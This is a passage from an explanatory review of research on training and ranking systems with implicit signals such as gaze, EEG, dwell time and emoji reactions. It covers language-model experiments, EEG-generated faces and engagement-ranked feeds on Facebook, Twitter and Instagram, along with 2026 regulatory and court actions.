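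The method made training faster but did not clearly make the chatbots better. A model based on Llama needed about 22 steps to converge instead of 41, and one based on Mistral needed about 31 instead of 53. GazeReward reduced the number of steps by a similar amount. A reward model not used in training scored the final chatbots about the same with and without gaze. Galliamov and colleagues used Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers for the Llama model, so some of the text was probably unpleasant. But the gaze predictors had learned from people reading other texts, and no one's gaze was recorded for these.

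### Writing text to slow readers down

Säuberli and colleagues came closest to optimising hard against a gaze signal. They wanted to make text easier or harder to read, for example for language learners, so they treated long reading times as a sign of difficulty rather than liking.

Their method leaves the language model itself unchanged and intervenes while it writes. The language model proposes several ways to continue a text, and a gaze predictor estimates the total reading time for each. The software then ranks the candidates by

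$$\log p + w\,g,$$

where $p$ is the probability the language model gives the text so far, $g$ is the predicted reading time on a standardised scale, and $w$ is a weight the user sets. A positive $w$ favours text that people read slowly, and a negative one favours text they read quickly.

The researchers used the gaze predictor to steer Llama 3.2 as it wrote short stories, and 24 people read versions with weights of −2, 0 and 2. Reading times rose and fell as intended, and so did how difficult people found the stories. Higher weights brought longer and rarer words. One story, about a girl who always comes second, began without the gaze predictor as "Emily had always been the bridesmaid, never the bride." At a weight of 5 it began "Emma's perpetual existence revolved around mediocrity" and soon broke down into a long chain of hyphenated words. Weights above 3 or below −3 often produced this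 kind of repetition, because the gaze predictor outweighed the language model's estimates of which words were plausible.

A developer who mistook slow reading for enjoyment and set a high weight would have got the same text. The optimiser raised reading time by making the stories harder to read, without making them more pleasant or more horrible. It was unlikely to make them more horrible because its predictor estimated only how long people look at each word when they first read it, which depends heavily on the word's length and rarity. A signal from real readers might also have rewarded shocking stories, but this experiment could not have shown that.

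### Has anyone shown a failure of sign?

None of these studies has directly shown a model learning from long viewing times to produce something people dislike. The table lists reasons they were unlikely to show this.

| Study | Source of the sign | Frightening or repellent material | Optimisation against the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Workers' choices | None reported | One round of DPO on fixed answers |
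| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Viewers' choices | None reported; severe artefacts removed | None |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, OASST-ETC | Volunteers' rankings | None reported | None |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, GazeReward | Human rankings and ratings | Possible in the text, but no real gaze | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Human and AI ratings | Possible in the text, but no real gaze | None |
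| Galliamov and colleagues | Reward model trained on human preferences | Probable in the text, but no real gaze | Reinforcement learning on the reward model's score |
| Säuberli and colleagues | Researchers' choice of weight | None reported | Strong at high weights, using predicted gaze |

Explicit labels protect a model only in the kinds of cases they cover. Suppose a few of Chang's workers had stared at a cruel or disgusting answer and then marked it as worse. The classifier could have learned from those comparisons that a long look sometimes means aversion. But with only two or three such cases among 695, it would probably still have learned that longer is better, and its accuracy would barely have dropped. A developer who then used it to label new conversations, without asking anyone what they preferred, could train a chatbot to give more answers that appall people.

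## What happens when models are trained on brain responses?

Researchers have also used EEG to steer image generators, to score their output and to train a language model. The P300, an EEG response, is convenient for this because it is fast and requires no deliberate action. But it is larger for whatever a person is looking for, so the meaning of a large response can depend on the instructions participants receive.

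### Generating attractive faces

In 2021 Michiel Spapé and colleagues in Helsinki and Copenhagen used brain responses to generate faces that particular people would find attractive. According to the University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder*, the researchers told 30 volunteers to pay attention to the faces they found attractive, and recorded their EEG as they viewed hundreds of artificial portraits one at a time. Machine learning software then analysed the responses, and an image generator used the results to produce new faces for each volunteer.

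The generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make images by trying to fool a second network that separates real images from generated ones. A GAN turns a list of numbers into a picture, and similar lists give similar faces. Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2020), in *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories*, explain how a closely related system makes use of this. Each face $i$ has a list $z_i$ of 512 numbers. A classifier examines the EEG response to that face and outputs $y_i = 1$ if it looks like a response to something the person was searching for, and $y_i = 0$ if not. The list for the new face is then

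$$\hat{z} = \frac{\sum_i y_i z_i}{\sum_i y_i},$$

which is the average over the faces marked 1. If most of those faces are young and have dark hair, the new face probably will too, although nobody programmed age or hair colour into the system.

Spapé and colleagues tested the new portraits double-blind, so neither the volunteers nor the staff running the test knew which images were which. The volunteers found a portrait attractive 86.7 percent of the time when it was meant to be attractive to them, compared with 20 percent when it was meant to be unattractive. Overall, their judgments matched the intent for about 83 percent of the portraits.

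The method worked, but this does not show that the P300 is a sign of attraction. The volunteers were looking for attractive faces, which made those faces the targets, like the high tones in an oddball experiment. A different instruction would have made other faces the targets.

Kangassalo and colleagues had already varied the instruction, asking 31 people to look in turn for faces that were male, female, young, old, smiling, not smiling, blond or dark-haired. The system generated faces of whichever kind the person was looking for. One to three months later, when participants chose the images that fitted each description, they picked the image built from target responses 90 percent of the time, images built from randomly shuffled responses 42 percent of the time, and the image built from non-target responses 2.5 percent of the time. The lowest rate for images built from target responses was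 77 percent, for faces that were not smiling. In *Brain Supervised Image Editing* (Davis, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2022), EEG from people looking for features such as "old" or "smiling" guided changes to images about as well as manual labels did.

If Spapé's volunteers had looked for ugly faces instead, the same procedure would presumably have generated ugly faces. This is an inference from the results for other categories, not a reported finding. The inference is safest if the classifier is retrained under the new instruction, because the training labels would then mark ugly faces as targets. A harder test would be to train the classifier on responses from people looking for attractive faces, then use it on people looking for ugly ones. If it detects only targets, it should pick out the ugly faces. If attraction itself contributes to the brain response, the classifier should do worse,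 and the size of the drop would help show how much it had relied on valence.

*Reading Attraction in the Brain* (2021), a blog post about the experiment, objects that the procedure would have worked without EEG if the volunteers had swiped left or right on each face. EEG might capture reactions that people would hide or not notice, but the researchers did not compare it with swiping.

### Scoring generated images

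*Use of Neural Signals to Evaluate the Quality of Generative Adversarial Network* (Wang, Healy and colleagues, 2019) describes Neuroscore, which uses the P300 to measure how realistic generated faces look. People can judge this by examining images one at a time, but that is slow, and automatic measures of image quality do not always agree with people's judgments.

Twelve participants watched images at a rate of four per second and searched for real faces. Each block of 240 images contained six photographs of real people, six faces from each of three GANs (DCGAN, BEGAN and PROGAN), and 216 images without faces. A generator's Neuroscore is the average size of the P300 to its faces, after processing to reduce background activity. A more realistic face should produce a larger P300 because it looks more like the target.

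In separate sessions, the participants saw images one at a time and pressed a button to say whether each was a real face. The middle column of the table shows the share of images they called real, calculated from the accuracy of their answers.

| Source of the faces | Called real | Average Neuroscore |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 0.5% | 0.583 |
| BEGAN | 18% | 0.676 |
| PROGAN | 30% | 0.837 |
| Photographs | 70% | 0.757 |

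Neuroscore ranked the three generators in the same order as the participants' judgements did, both overall and for 11 of the 12 participants individually. Three standard automatic measures differed from the participants by ranking DCGAN above BEGAN. Wang and colleagues report a correlation between Neuroscore and the accuracy of people's answers of −0.77 after adjusting for differences between participants, and −0.56 without that adjustment. The correlation is negative because people answer less accurately when a fake is convincing.

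But the photographs do not belong in that correlation, because low accuracy means that people took the fakes for real but the photographs for fakes. Accuracy was about 70 percent for both PROGAN faces and photographs, so people called the photographs real more than twice as often as the PROGAN faces. Wang and colleagues take the similar accuracy as a sign that the PROGAN faces were convincing. 11 of the 12 participants had a larger P300 to the PROGAN faces than to the photographs. Leaving out the photographs strengthens the correlation to −0.83, so Neuroscore did track realism among these three generators, but it also gave the best fakes a higher score than photographs of real people.

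Wang and colleagues suggest that the PROGAN faces were easier to spot. The PROGAN images had plain or blurred backgrounds, while the photographs included skies, rooms and jewellery. A P300 tends to be smaller when a target is harder to pick out. If this is right, Neuroscore partly measures how quickly a face stands out in a fast stream of pictures.

Rarity probably contributed too, since only one image in ten was a face of any kind. *Synthetic-Neuroscore* (Wang, She and colleagues, 2019) notes that even DCGAN faces produced a P300, although participants almost never mistook them for real ones. Familiarity and attractiveness could also affect the score. *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces* (Proverbio and Dosaikina, 2026) cites behavioural studies in which people often judged AI-generated faces more familiar or attractive than real ones.

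A face could also produce a large P300 because it is horrible. Pictures from horror scenes did so in the experiment by Song and colleagues, and a badly distorted face might do the same. The instruction to search for real faces raises the response to realistic ones, but other striking features can also raise it.

*Synthetic-Neuroscore* describes networks that predict the score from images, so developers can evaluate a generator without recording EEG. Wang and colleagues had also suggested using the P300 to train image generators. A developer could therefore train a generator on the predicted score for as long as they liked. The generator might learn to make faces on plain backgrounds, which would raise the score without making the faces more realistic. It might also find distortions that raise the score, particularly if the network predicting it had not been trained on such images. As with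 synthetic gaze, the predicted score would not reflect how the current viewer felt.

### Learning to write positive film reviews

In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) used EEG to produce training labels for a language model. The EEG came from an existing dataset, recorded while 12 people read 400 sentences from film reviews and tried to work out whether each was positive, negative or neutral.

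Harada and Oseki paired the sentences and marked the positive one as preferred over the neutral or negative one. On these pairs they trained a decoder, a version of Llama 3 that receives both the text and the EEG recorded as people read each word. It gives each sentence a score $s$, and training minimises

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})}\big)$$

over the pairs, which pushes the chosen sentence's score above the rejected one's. The table shows how often the decoder preferred the positive sentence when tested on sentences outside its training data.

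| Input to the decoder | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text alone | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

Most of the performance came from the text, and adding EEG improved it by 3.6 percentage points for the first model and 2.5 for the second. EEG's contribution looks larger when compared with random noise, because adding noise made the decoder worse than using text alone. The EEG may also have helped by carrying clues to each word's length or difficulty, rather than a reaction to sentiment, because each recording covered the time the reader spent looking at the word. The comparison with noise cannot rule this out, since random noise contains no such clues.

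The labels determined which sentences counted as good before the decoder was given any EEG. If Harada and Oseki had marked the negative sentences as preferred, a decoder with every score multiplied by −1 would have reached the same 82.9 percent on the reversed pairs, using the same brain recordings, and would have scored negative reviews higher.

A positive review is also not necessarily pleasant to read. A reader might enjoy a witty attack on a bad film and be bored by a string of compliments, but the compliments would still be labelled as the text they preferred. Since the readers' task was to identify the sentiment, their brain activity may partly reflect that judgement rather than any feeling about the review.

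Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's preferences to train GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters, by DPO. When OpenAI's GPT-4o compared reviews written by the trained and original models, it more often rated the trained model's as more positive. Training on human ratings, or on the preferences of a decoder that used only text, worked about as well. Only 47 of the sentences had human ratings, so all three versions were trained on the same 506 pairs to keep the comparison fair. The human ratings measured the sentences' sentiment, not how much people liked reading them.

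When trained on more pairs, the model became more positive even when the opening of a review was clearly negative. One prompt began "Do we really need a 77-minute film to tell us", and the trained model answered "Absolutely!" and praised the film. The training had achieved its stated aim, but the result would have been useless to someone who wanted help finishing a negative review.

### Adjusting virtual reality

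*Neuroadaptive haptics* (2025) describes a system that learns from each user's judgements. Fourteen people wore a virtual reality headset, an EEG cap and a vibrating glove, and repeatedly picked up a virtual object and moved it to a target. The object changed colour when they grabbed it, sometimes with a sound, a vibration or both. After each of 140 rounds, they used a slider to rate how consistent the experience felt with the real world.

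The researchers split each person's ratings at the median and trained a decoder to tell higher-rated rounds from lower-rated ones, using EEG from just after the grab. The decoder was right about 70 percent of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of relevant rounds it found with the share of its detections that were correct, was 0.8.

A reinforcement learning program then searched for the best of the four settings for each person. It estimated how good each setting was and usually chose one with a high estimate or one it had seldom tried, but occasionally chose at random. Its reward was the slider rating in one session and the EEG decoder's output in the other. The program stopped once it had chosen the same setting five times in a row. Eight people had usable data from both sessions. The program settled on the setting they had originally rated highest for three of them when the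 reward was the rating, and for two when it was the decoder's output. Random choice would be right for two of the eight on average.

The ratings did hardly any better than the brain signal, so the signal was probably not the main problem. The researchers blame the small number of rounds, usually 25 to 30. They also found that people's ratings of two of the settings rose over time. The decoder may also have relied on something other than the person's judgement. Vibration had the highest average rating and sound the lowest, so a decoder that only recognised the brain's response to a sound could predict some of the ratings. The researchers removed early traces of the vibration from the recordings, but a sound or a vibration can affect the EEG for longer than that.

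Each person's own ratings provided the decoder's positive and negative labels, although they measured realism, not pleasure. Splitting the ratings at the median also discarded whether an experience was good or bad overall. About half the rounds would have gone into the lower group even if someone had found them all convincing, and about half would have counted as good even if they had all felt wrong. The decoder could therefore learn which experiences were better than others, but not whether any was good enough.

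### Do brain responses reveal preferences people don't report?

In *Contradicted by the Brain*, Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2022) make a stronger claim for EEG, that it can reveal preferences people do not report. If this is right, brain responses might give a different sign, liking or aversion, from people's answers. They showed 31 people a stream of 240 generated faces, two per second, and asked them to count the ones they found attractive. After every 60 faces, participants selected the attractive ones from a display of all 60. Each face appeared six times over the experiment.

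The P300 was larger for faces that participants selected, and larger still for faces they selected more often. For 28 of the 31 participants, a classifier predicted the selections from EEG better than chance. This is unsurprising, because the participants were again searching for attractive faces.

Davis and colleagues then looked only at the faces that a participant had never selected. The response over the back of the head was larger for faces with high or middling popularity among the other participants than for unpopular ones. They trained classifiers to separate popular faces from unpopular ones, and these did better than chance for 13 of the 25 people with suitable data. Given one face of each kind, the average classifier would have picked the popular one about 60 percent of the time. Davis and colleagues conclude that for about half of these people, brain responses contradicted their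 stated preferences.

A simpler explanation is that the participants could only say yes or no. Suppose someone selects every face they would rate 7 or more out of 10. They will reject both a 6 and a 2, but the 6 looks more like what they are searching for and may produce a larger P300. If other people have similar tastes, the 6 will usually be more popular too. The P300 would then reflect a difference that a yes-or-no answer can't record, without contradicting that answer.

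The sex of the faces may also have mattered. Half looked male and half female, and 26 of the 31 participants said they preferred one sex. A man looking for attractive women might pay more attention to any woman's face than to a man's, even if he rejects both. People who share his preference would also rank women's faces higher. A classifier could therefore do fairly well by telling women's faces from men's, without detecting any hidden attraction.

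Davis and colleagues say the cause is unclear. They suggest that participants may find a face attractive but decide it is "not my type", or that the brain response may reflect knowledge of what others find attractive. If the second explanation is right, the response does not show that the participant liked the face.

The least popular faces produced a smaller brain response than those in the middle, which unsigned salience alone does not explain well. Unusually attractive and unusually unattractive faces can both produce larger responses than average-looking ones, so if people had responded only to how striking a face was, the least popular faces should have produced the larger response. Attention to possible targets explains the result better, because a face in the middle is more likely than an unpopular one to be worth considering. Salience could still have contributed, and it could matter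 more when people are not searching for anything in particular.

Ruotsalo and others repeat the claim in *Modeling User Preferences via Brain-Computer Interfacing* (Leiva, Traver and colleagues, 2024) and say it casts doubt on the reliability of explicit and behavioural signals. But the popularity rankings came entirely from explicit selections, so the result depends on those selections being fairly reliable. Leiva and colleagues also warn that people may attend to something only because it is salient or outrageous. They present this as a weakness of behavioural signals such as dwell time, but it applies equally to the P300.

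Researchers could test the claim by asking the same people to count unattractive faces. If popular faces that a person had never selected still produced the larger response, resemblance to the targets could not explain it. Researchers could then check whether people liked those faces after all by asking for ratings on a finer scale or letting them choose which faces to see again.

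## What do feeds ranked by engagement end up showing?

Social media companies have ranked feeds by engagement for years, so feeds provide far more data than laboratory studies of gaze and EEG. The data is harder to interpret, because the ranking usually combines several kinds of engagement. Reactions and comments can show whether someone is pleased or angry, unlike dwell time and watch time, but a ranking formula may ignore the difference.

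### Facebook's angry reactions

From 2017, Facebook's ranking formula counted every emoji reaction as five likes, whether it was "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry", according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. The article summarises a Washington Post investigation of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave to Congress and the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

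If one post got 100 likes and another got 30 angry reactions, and nothing else counted, the first would score 100 and the second 150, so the post that made people angry would rank higher. Facebook knew which emoji each person had picked, and so roughly whether they liked or disliked the post, but the formula discarded that information.

Facebook weighted emoji reactions heavily because people were talking to each other less on the platform. The company also reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step, so it suggested a stronger emotional impression than a like did. Nieman Lab (2021), which also covered the documents, quotes an employee who asked whether the formula would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. Another employee warned that it could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had encouraged people to use the angry face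 on posts they disliked, and each angry reaction helped to promote the post.

An "angry" reaction is still only a rough guide to what someone wants to see. A reader who reacts angrily to a report of police corruption may be furious with the police but glad to have read the report. Similarly, people who react "sad" to news of a friend's bereavement may still want to have seen it, and "wow" is very ambiguous. If Facebook had given "angry" a negative weight, it would have demoted some posts that people valued.

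In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The company considered reducing the weight of emoji reactions in its ranking that year but dropped the idea at the last moment. One employee wrote that the company had been cautious "by not trying to distinguish different reaction types and hence different emotions". In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of an emoji reaction to one and a half likes, and eventually set the weight of "angry" to zero. According to Nieman Lab, the company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

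The 2019 finding is a correlation, and false stories might have spread widely for reasons unrelated to the emoji. Setting the weight to zero gave stronger evidence, because Facebook changed the formula and then looked at what users saw. But these press accounts do not include how much users' feeds changed or whether Facebook compared randomly chosen groups of users. If it only compared the feed before and after, other changes to the ranking could have contributed.

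The documents also describe a safeguard that failed on the highest-scoring posts. When Facebook's software judged a post to be bad, it could halve the post's score, which pushed most such posts far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the same danger from very large errors in their theoretical work.

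### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Leaked documents rarely show whether users wanted the posts that a formula chose. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) put this question to 806 American Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's personalised ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's own choices about whom to follow.

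Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan each one was and whether its author expressed hostility toward the other side. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

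| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Anxiety felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Sadness felt by the reader | +0.09 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
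| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness and less of the other three emotions, because Twitter tested its ranking partly by whether people kept coming back. A ranker that selected for arousal and ignored valence would produce this rise in all four emotions, although anger rose more than happiness. Among political tweets, the difference in the anger that authors expressed was even larger, at 0.75.

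Twitter's engagement-based ranking did slightly better than chronological order at choosing tweets people wanted to see. It did worse with political tweets, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline.

This is strong evidence about what Twitter's ranking selected at the time. The researchers registered their main hypotheses and analysis in advance, and GPT-4's judgements of the tweets broadly agreed with the participants'. But the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also answered questions about every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them.

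The audit cannot show which signal was responsible. In April 2023, shortly after the study, Twitter's formula used predictions of ten behaviours, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. So the formula gave some weight to time, although Narayanan had welcomed the absence of dwell time. But two minutes is far longer than an ordinary pause while scrolling, and angry replies could explain the results just as well as time spent looking.

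### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a third timeline for each person. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to. The new timeline consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets from the pool of about twenty, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

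As a side effect, the new timeline showed readers fewer tweets from the other political side, which accounted for almost all of the drop in partisanship. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's answers separated the tweets they wanted from the ones they did not, but some of the tweets they wanted were abusive towards their opponents.

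When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the timeline contained much less hostility without showing people more tweets from their own political side. They caution that twenty tweets is a small pool, and that Twitter had already selected about half of them for engagement. People might welcome civil tweets from political opponents if more were available. The researchers made the timeline by re-sorting tweets that participants had already rated, so the analysis does not show whether anyone would have used Twitter less with it.

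The side effect may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite Agan and others' study of Facebook posts, which defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer.

### What happens when toxic posts disappear

A company that relies on advertising may care less about what people say they want than about whether they stay. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues ran a field experiment on this, which one of them describes in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. For six weeks in the summer of 2022, a browser extension tracked the activity of 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a randomly chosen group of them, it also hid toxic posts and comments, meaning ones that an algorithm predicted at least two in ten people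 would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

Users in that group spent about 9 percent less time on Facebook each day, and saw and clicked on fewer ads. A combined measure of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, with the largest effect on Facebook and the smallest on YouTube. Users made up part of the difference by spending more time on other platforms, such as Reddit. Their own posts were also less toxic, although the extension never hid those.

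Because the researchers assigned people at random, the experiment is good evidence that hiding toxic material reduced use, though it does not show why. People may miss quarrels they enjoyed, but hiding comments also leaves less to read and can make the remaining conversation harder to follow.

This result differs from Facebook's finding that people were just as active after it set the weight of "angry" to zero, perhaps because the interventions were different. Facebook stopped promoting posts for the anger they caused but left them on the site, while the extension hid posts and comments, including many that were only mildly rude. A platform might therefore be able to stop rewarding anger with little loss of activity, even if removing every rude remark would drive some people away.

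A second experiment, with 4,120 people, compared engagement with welfare. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to click through to the comments. To measure welfare, the researchers asked how much money each person would want for a future task reading similar posts. Someone who finds the posts unpleasant should ask for more. The answers were mixed, but some toxic posts made people worse off by this measure while still attracting clicks.

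Such clicks resemble the morbid curiosity that Oosterwijk studied. But only some of the posts lowered welfare, so the experiment does not support treating every toxic post as unwanted.

### Reading more and subscribing less

A newspaper can compare what holds its readers' attention with their decisions to pay. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (Yan and Miller, 2026) studied the registered users of a major European newspaper's website over 40 weeks in the late 2010s. A language model scored each article for several kinds of polarisation, including emotional "us versus them" language, which the researchers call affective polarisation.

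People who choose polarising articles may differ from other readers in many ways, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Yan and Miller first recorded which topics each person read about over twelve weeks. In later weeks, the newspaper sometimes published more polarising articles on a topic, usually because of events in the news. Someone who mostly read about economics would then see more of them when the economics coverage became more heated. The researchers used these changes to estimate the effect of reading one more polarising article.

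Each additional article raised the reader's time on the site that week by about 11.6 percent, a barely statistically significant result. The additional articles had no detectable effect on whether readers subscribed. Readers opened more articles but did not spend measurably longer on each one or visit on more days.

Yan and Miller used a national election to make a second estimate, comparing readers in the newspaper's home country with readers in a neighbouring country that shared the language but was not voting. Over the two weeks around the election, each additional polarising article lowered a reader's chance of subscribing that week by an estimated 1.6 percentage points. That cannot be true of a typical reader, whose weekly chance of subscribing was normally only 0.63 percent, so the estimate is better evidence that subscriptions fell than of how much they fell. Existing subscribers also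 appeared more likely to cancel, but that estimate was very imprecise.

An election could also reduce subscriptions in other ways, such as by filling television and social media with free political coverage. Yan and Miller found no earlier decline among readers in the home country relative to readers in the neighbouring one. Use of the site also rose around the election, which is hard to explain if free coverage was drawing readers away. These findings make the alternative explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

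Editors chose almost everything on the site, so the study did not test a ranking algorithm. But its results suggest that an algorithm trained on time spent on the site might have learned to promote the polarising articles. Training on subscriptions would have given it no basis for promoting them in an ordinary week, and it might have learned to avoid them around the election.

### The case for trusting engagement

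Economists often infer what people want from what they do, an approach they call revealed preference. On this view, a click or a share is more reliable evidence than a survey answer, because people like to describe themselves as more high-minded than they are. A feed that fills with angry posts may therefore be showing users what they want. The 9 percent drop in time on Facebook fits this account, since people used the site less when the posts they saw became more polite.

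Low-quality news also gets more engagement than high-quality news on platforms that do not rank posts by engagement. For *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected more than 10 million posts with links to news sites from seven platforms in January 2024. They scored each site's quality by combining ratings from fact-checkers, journalists and academics. When the same user posted links to both, links to the lowest-quality sites received about 7 percent more likes and reshares than links to the highest-quality sites. The pattern appeared on all seven platforms, including Mastodon, which has no engagement-based ranking.

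So this preference can arise without an algorithm, and changing one might not remove it. On X, where data on views were available, low quality was only a fifth as strongly related to views as to engagement, so greater exposure cannot fully explain the extra likes and reshares. But these are correlations, and low-quality sites may cover different stories or write more provocative headlines. High-quality news also received far more engagement in total, because people posted much more of it.

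Likes and reshares are deliberate. Someone who presses "like" has usually approved of something, and even someone who reshares a post to mock it has decided to pass it on. Autoplay can start a video without any decision by the viewer, so a defence of engagement ranking based on likes and reshares does not easily extend to watch time. Revealed preference is most persuasive when people know what they are choosing and could easily have chosen otherwise.

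People can also have good reasons to seek out things that upset them. A voter may read about a corrupt minister, or a parent about a contaminated water supply, without enjoying it. A feed that removed everything unpleasant would fail them both. So the readers' greater anger and sadness in the Twitter audit would not alone show that the ranking had failed. Their answers about which political tweets they wanted are better evidence, because they could have said they wanted a tweet that made them angry.

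People have sometimes blamed algorithms for choices that users made themselves. Many writers suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme political videos. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues review, found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites.

Some experiments have found that ranking has little effect on what people believe. A 2023 study by Guess and colleagues found that the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on hostility between political groups, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. The Twitter audit asked people how they felt immediately after reading each tweet, so it may have picked up brief irritation that didn't last.

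People can dislike what a feed shows them without changing their political opinions, so a lack of lasting political effects does not mean that they liked what they saw. An experiment that changes the feed for only some users also cannot detect effects on what everyone writes, such as authors writing more angry posts after learning that those posts reach more people.

### Evidence on watch time

None of the studies above isolates watch time, although platforms rely on it. According to a December 2021 press report cited by Milli and colleagues, TikTok's algorithm predicted how long a user would watch each video and whether they would like it or comment on it. X's published code also gives posts credit for predicted dwell. Long viewing can therefore push a post up the feed, but these sources don't measure how often the viewer would rather have seen something else.

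Users have described this happening to them. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), Milton, Runningen and colleagues held seven workshops with 21 people who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, some self-diagnosed. They discussed their experiences with feeds and then designed better ones. Milton and colleagues call it "flattening" when a platform treats an action as having a single meaning, although people do it for different reasons.

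Watch time was one of the participants' main examples. One participant said that platforms cannot tell whether a person who watches something is "satisfied or enraged by it", and described being drawn into videos that fed self-hatred. People who wanted to correct a stigmatising video about mental illness also worried that the platform would treat their comment as interest and show them more such videos.

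Participants wanted more control over when they saw emotionally heavy material, but they did not want feeds to remove all of it. Some had found comfort in other people's accounts of illness and disability when they saw them at the right moment. Many felt that buttons for declining such material had no effect, and one described blocking something about seven times and still seeing it.

The workshops are good evidence of how these users experienced their feeds, but weaker evidence of how the feeds worked. Milton and colleagues did not examine viewing logs or ranking scores, and they call the participants' explanations folk theories. A person may blame watch time for a video that appeared because they had searched for the topic or a friend had liked it.

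An internal Meta study measured a similar pattern. According to *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then examined samples of the posts each had seen on Instagram over three months. Its researchers looked for posts that prominently displayed certain body parts, judged people's bodies, or concerned disordered eating or a negative body image.

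Such posts made up 10.5 percent of what Instagram showed to the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using it, compared with 3.3 percent for the other teenagers. Posts in Meta's categories for mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering made up 27 percent of what the 223 saw, compared with 13.6 percent for the others.

We would expect this if unhappy teenagers looked longer at such posts and Instagram responded by showing them more of these posts, as in the invented example of the spider videos. But Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of cause and effect. The teenagers may have sought out the posts, or the posts may have made them unhappy. The report does not include how long anyone looked at a post or how much viewing time counted in the ranking, so we cannot tell from it whether watch time was responsible.

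Meta could not easily have identified these posts by other means. The researchers found that Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch rule violations, missed 98.5 percent of the sensitive content. Most of the posts broke no rule. A Meta spokesman said the study showed the company's commitment to improving its products, and that since July 2025 the company had halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers saw on Instagram.

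To isolate the effect of watch time, a platform would have to change only the weight of watch time in its ranking formula for a random group of users, then ask people which posts they had wanted to see. Facebook did something close to this with the weight of its angry emoji, but none of the evidence above comes from such a test of watch time.

### Regulators and courts in 2026

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system among the causes. It cites research suggesting that constant rewards of new content can put users into "autopilot mode" and weaken their self-control. If so, much of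 their viewing time would be poor evidence of what they want. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

In November, the European Commission made a further preliminary finding about what TikTok recommends. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect". *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) explains that the Commission was particularly concerned that young people and vulnerable adults repeatedly see material that can harm their mental health. Dittmer compares this with Amnesty International research, which found that TikTok could draw children who engaged with mental health videos toward depressive and suicidal content. The Commission's findings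 are provisional and concern the whole design of the feed rather than watch time alone.

A Los Angeles jury found in March that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge later refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The jury was deciding whether the companies were responsible for one person's injuries, so its verdict does not show how well watch time measures what people want.

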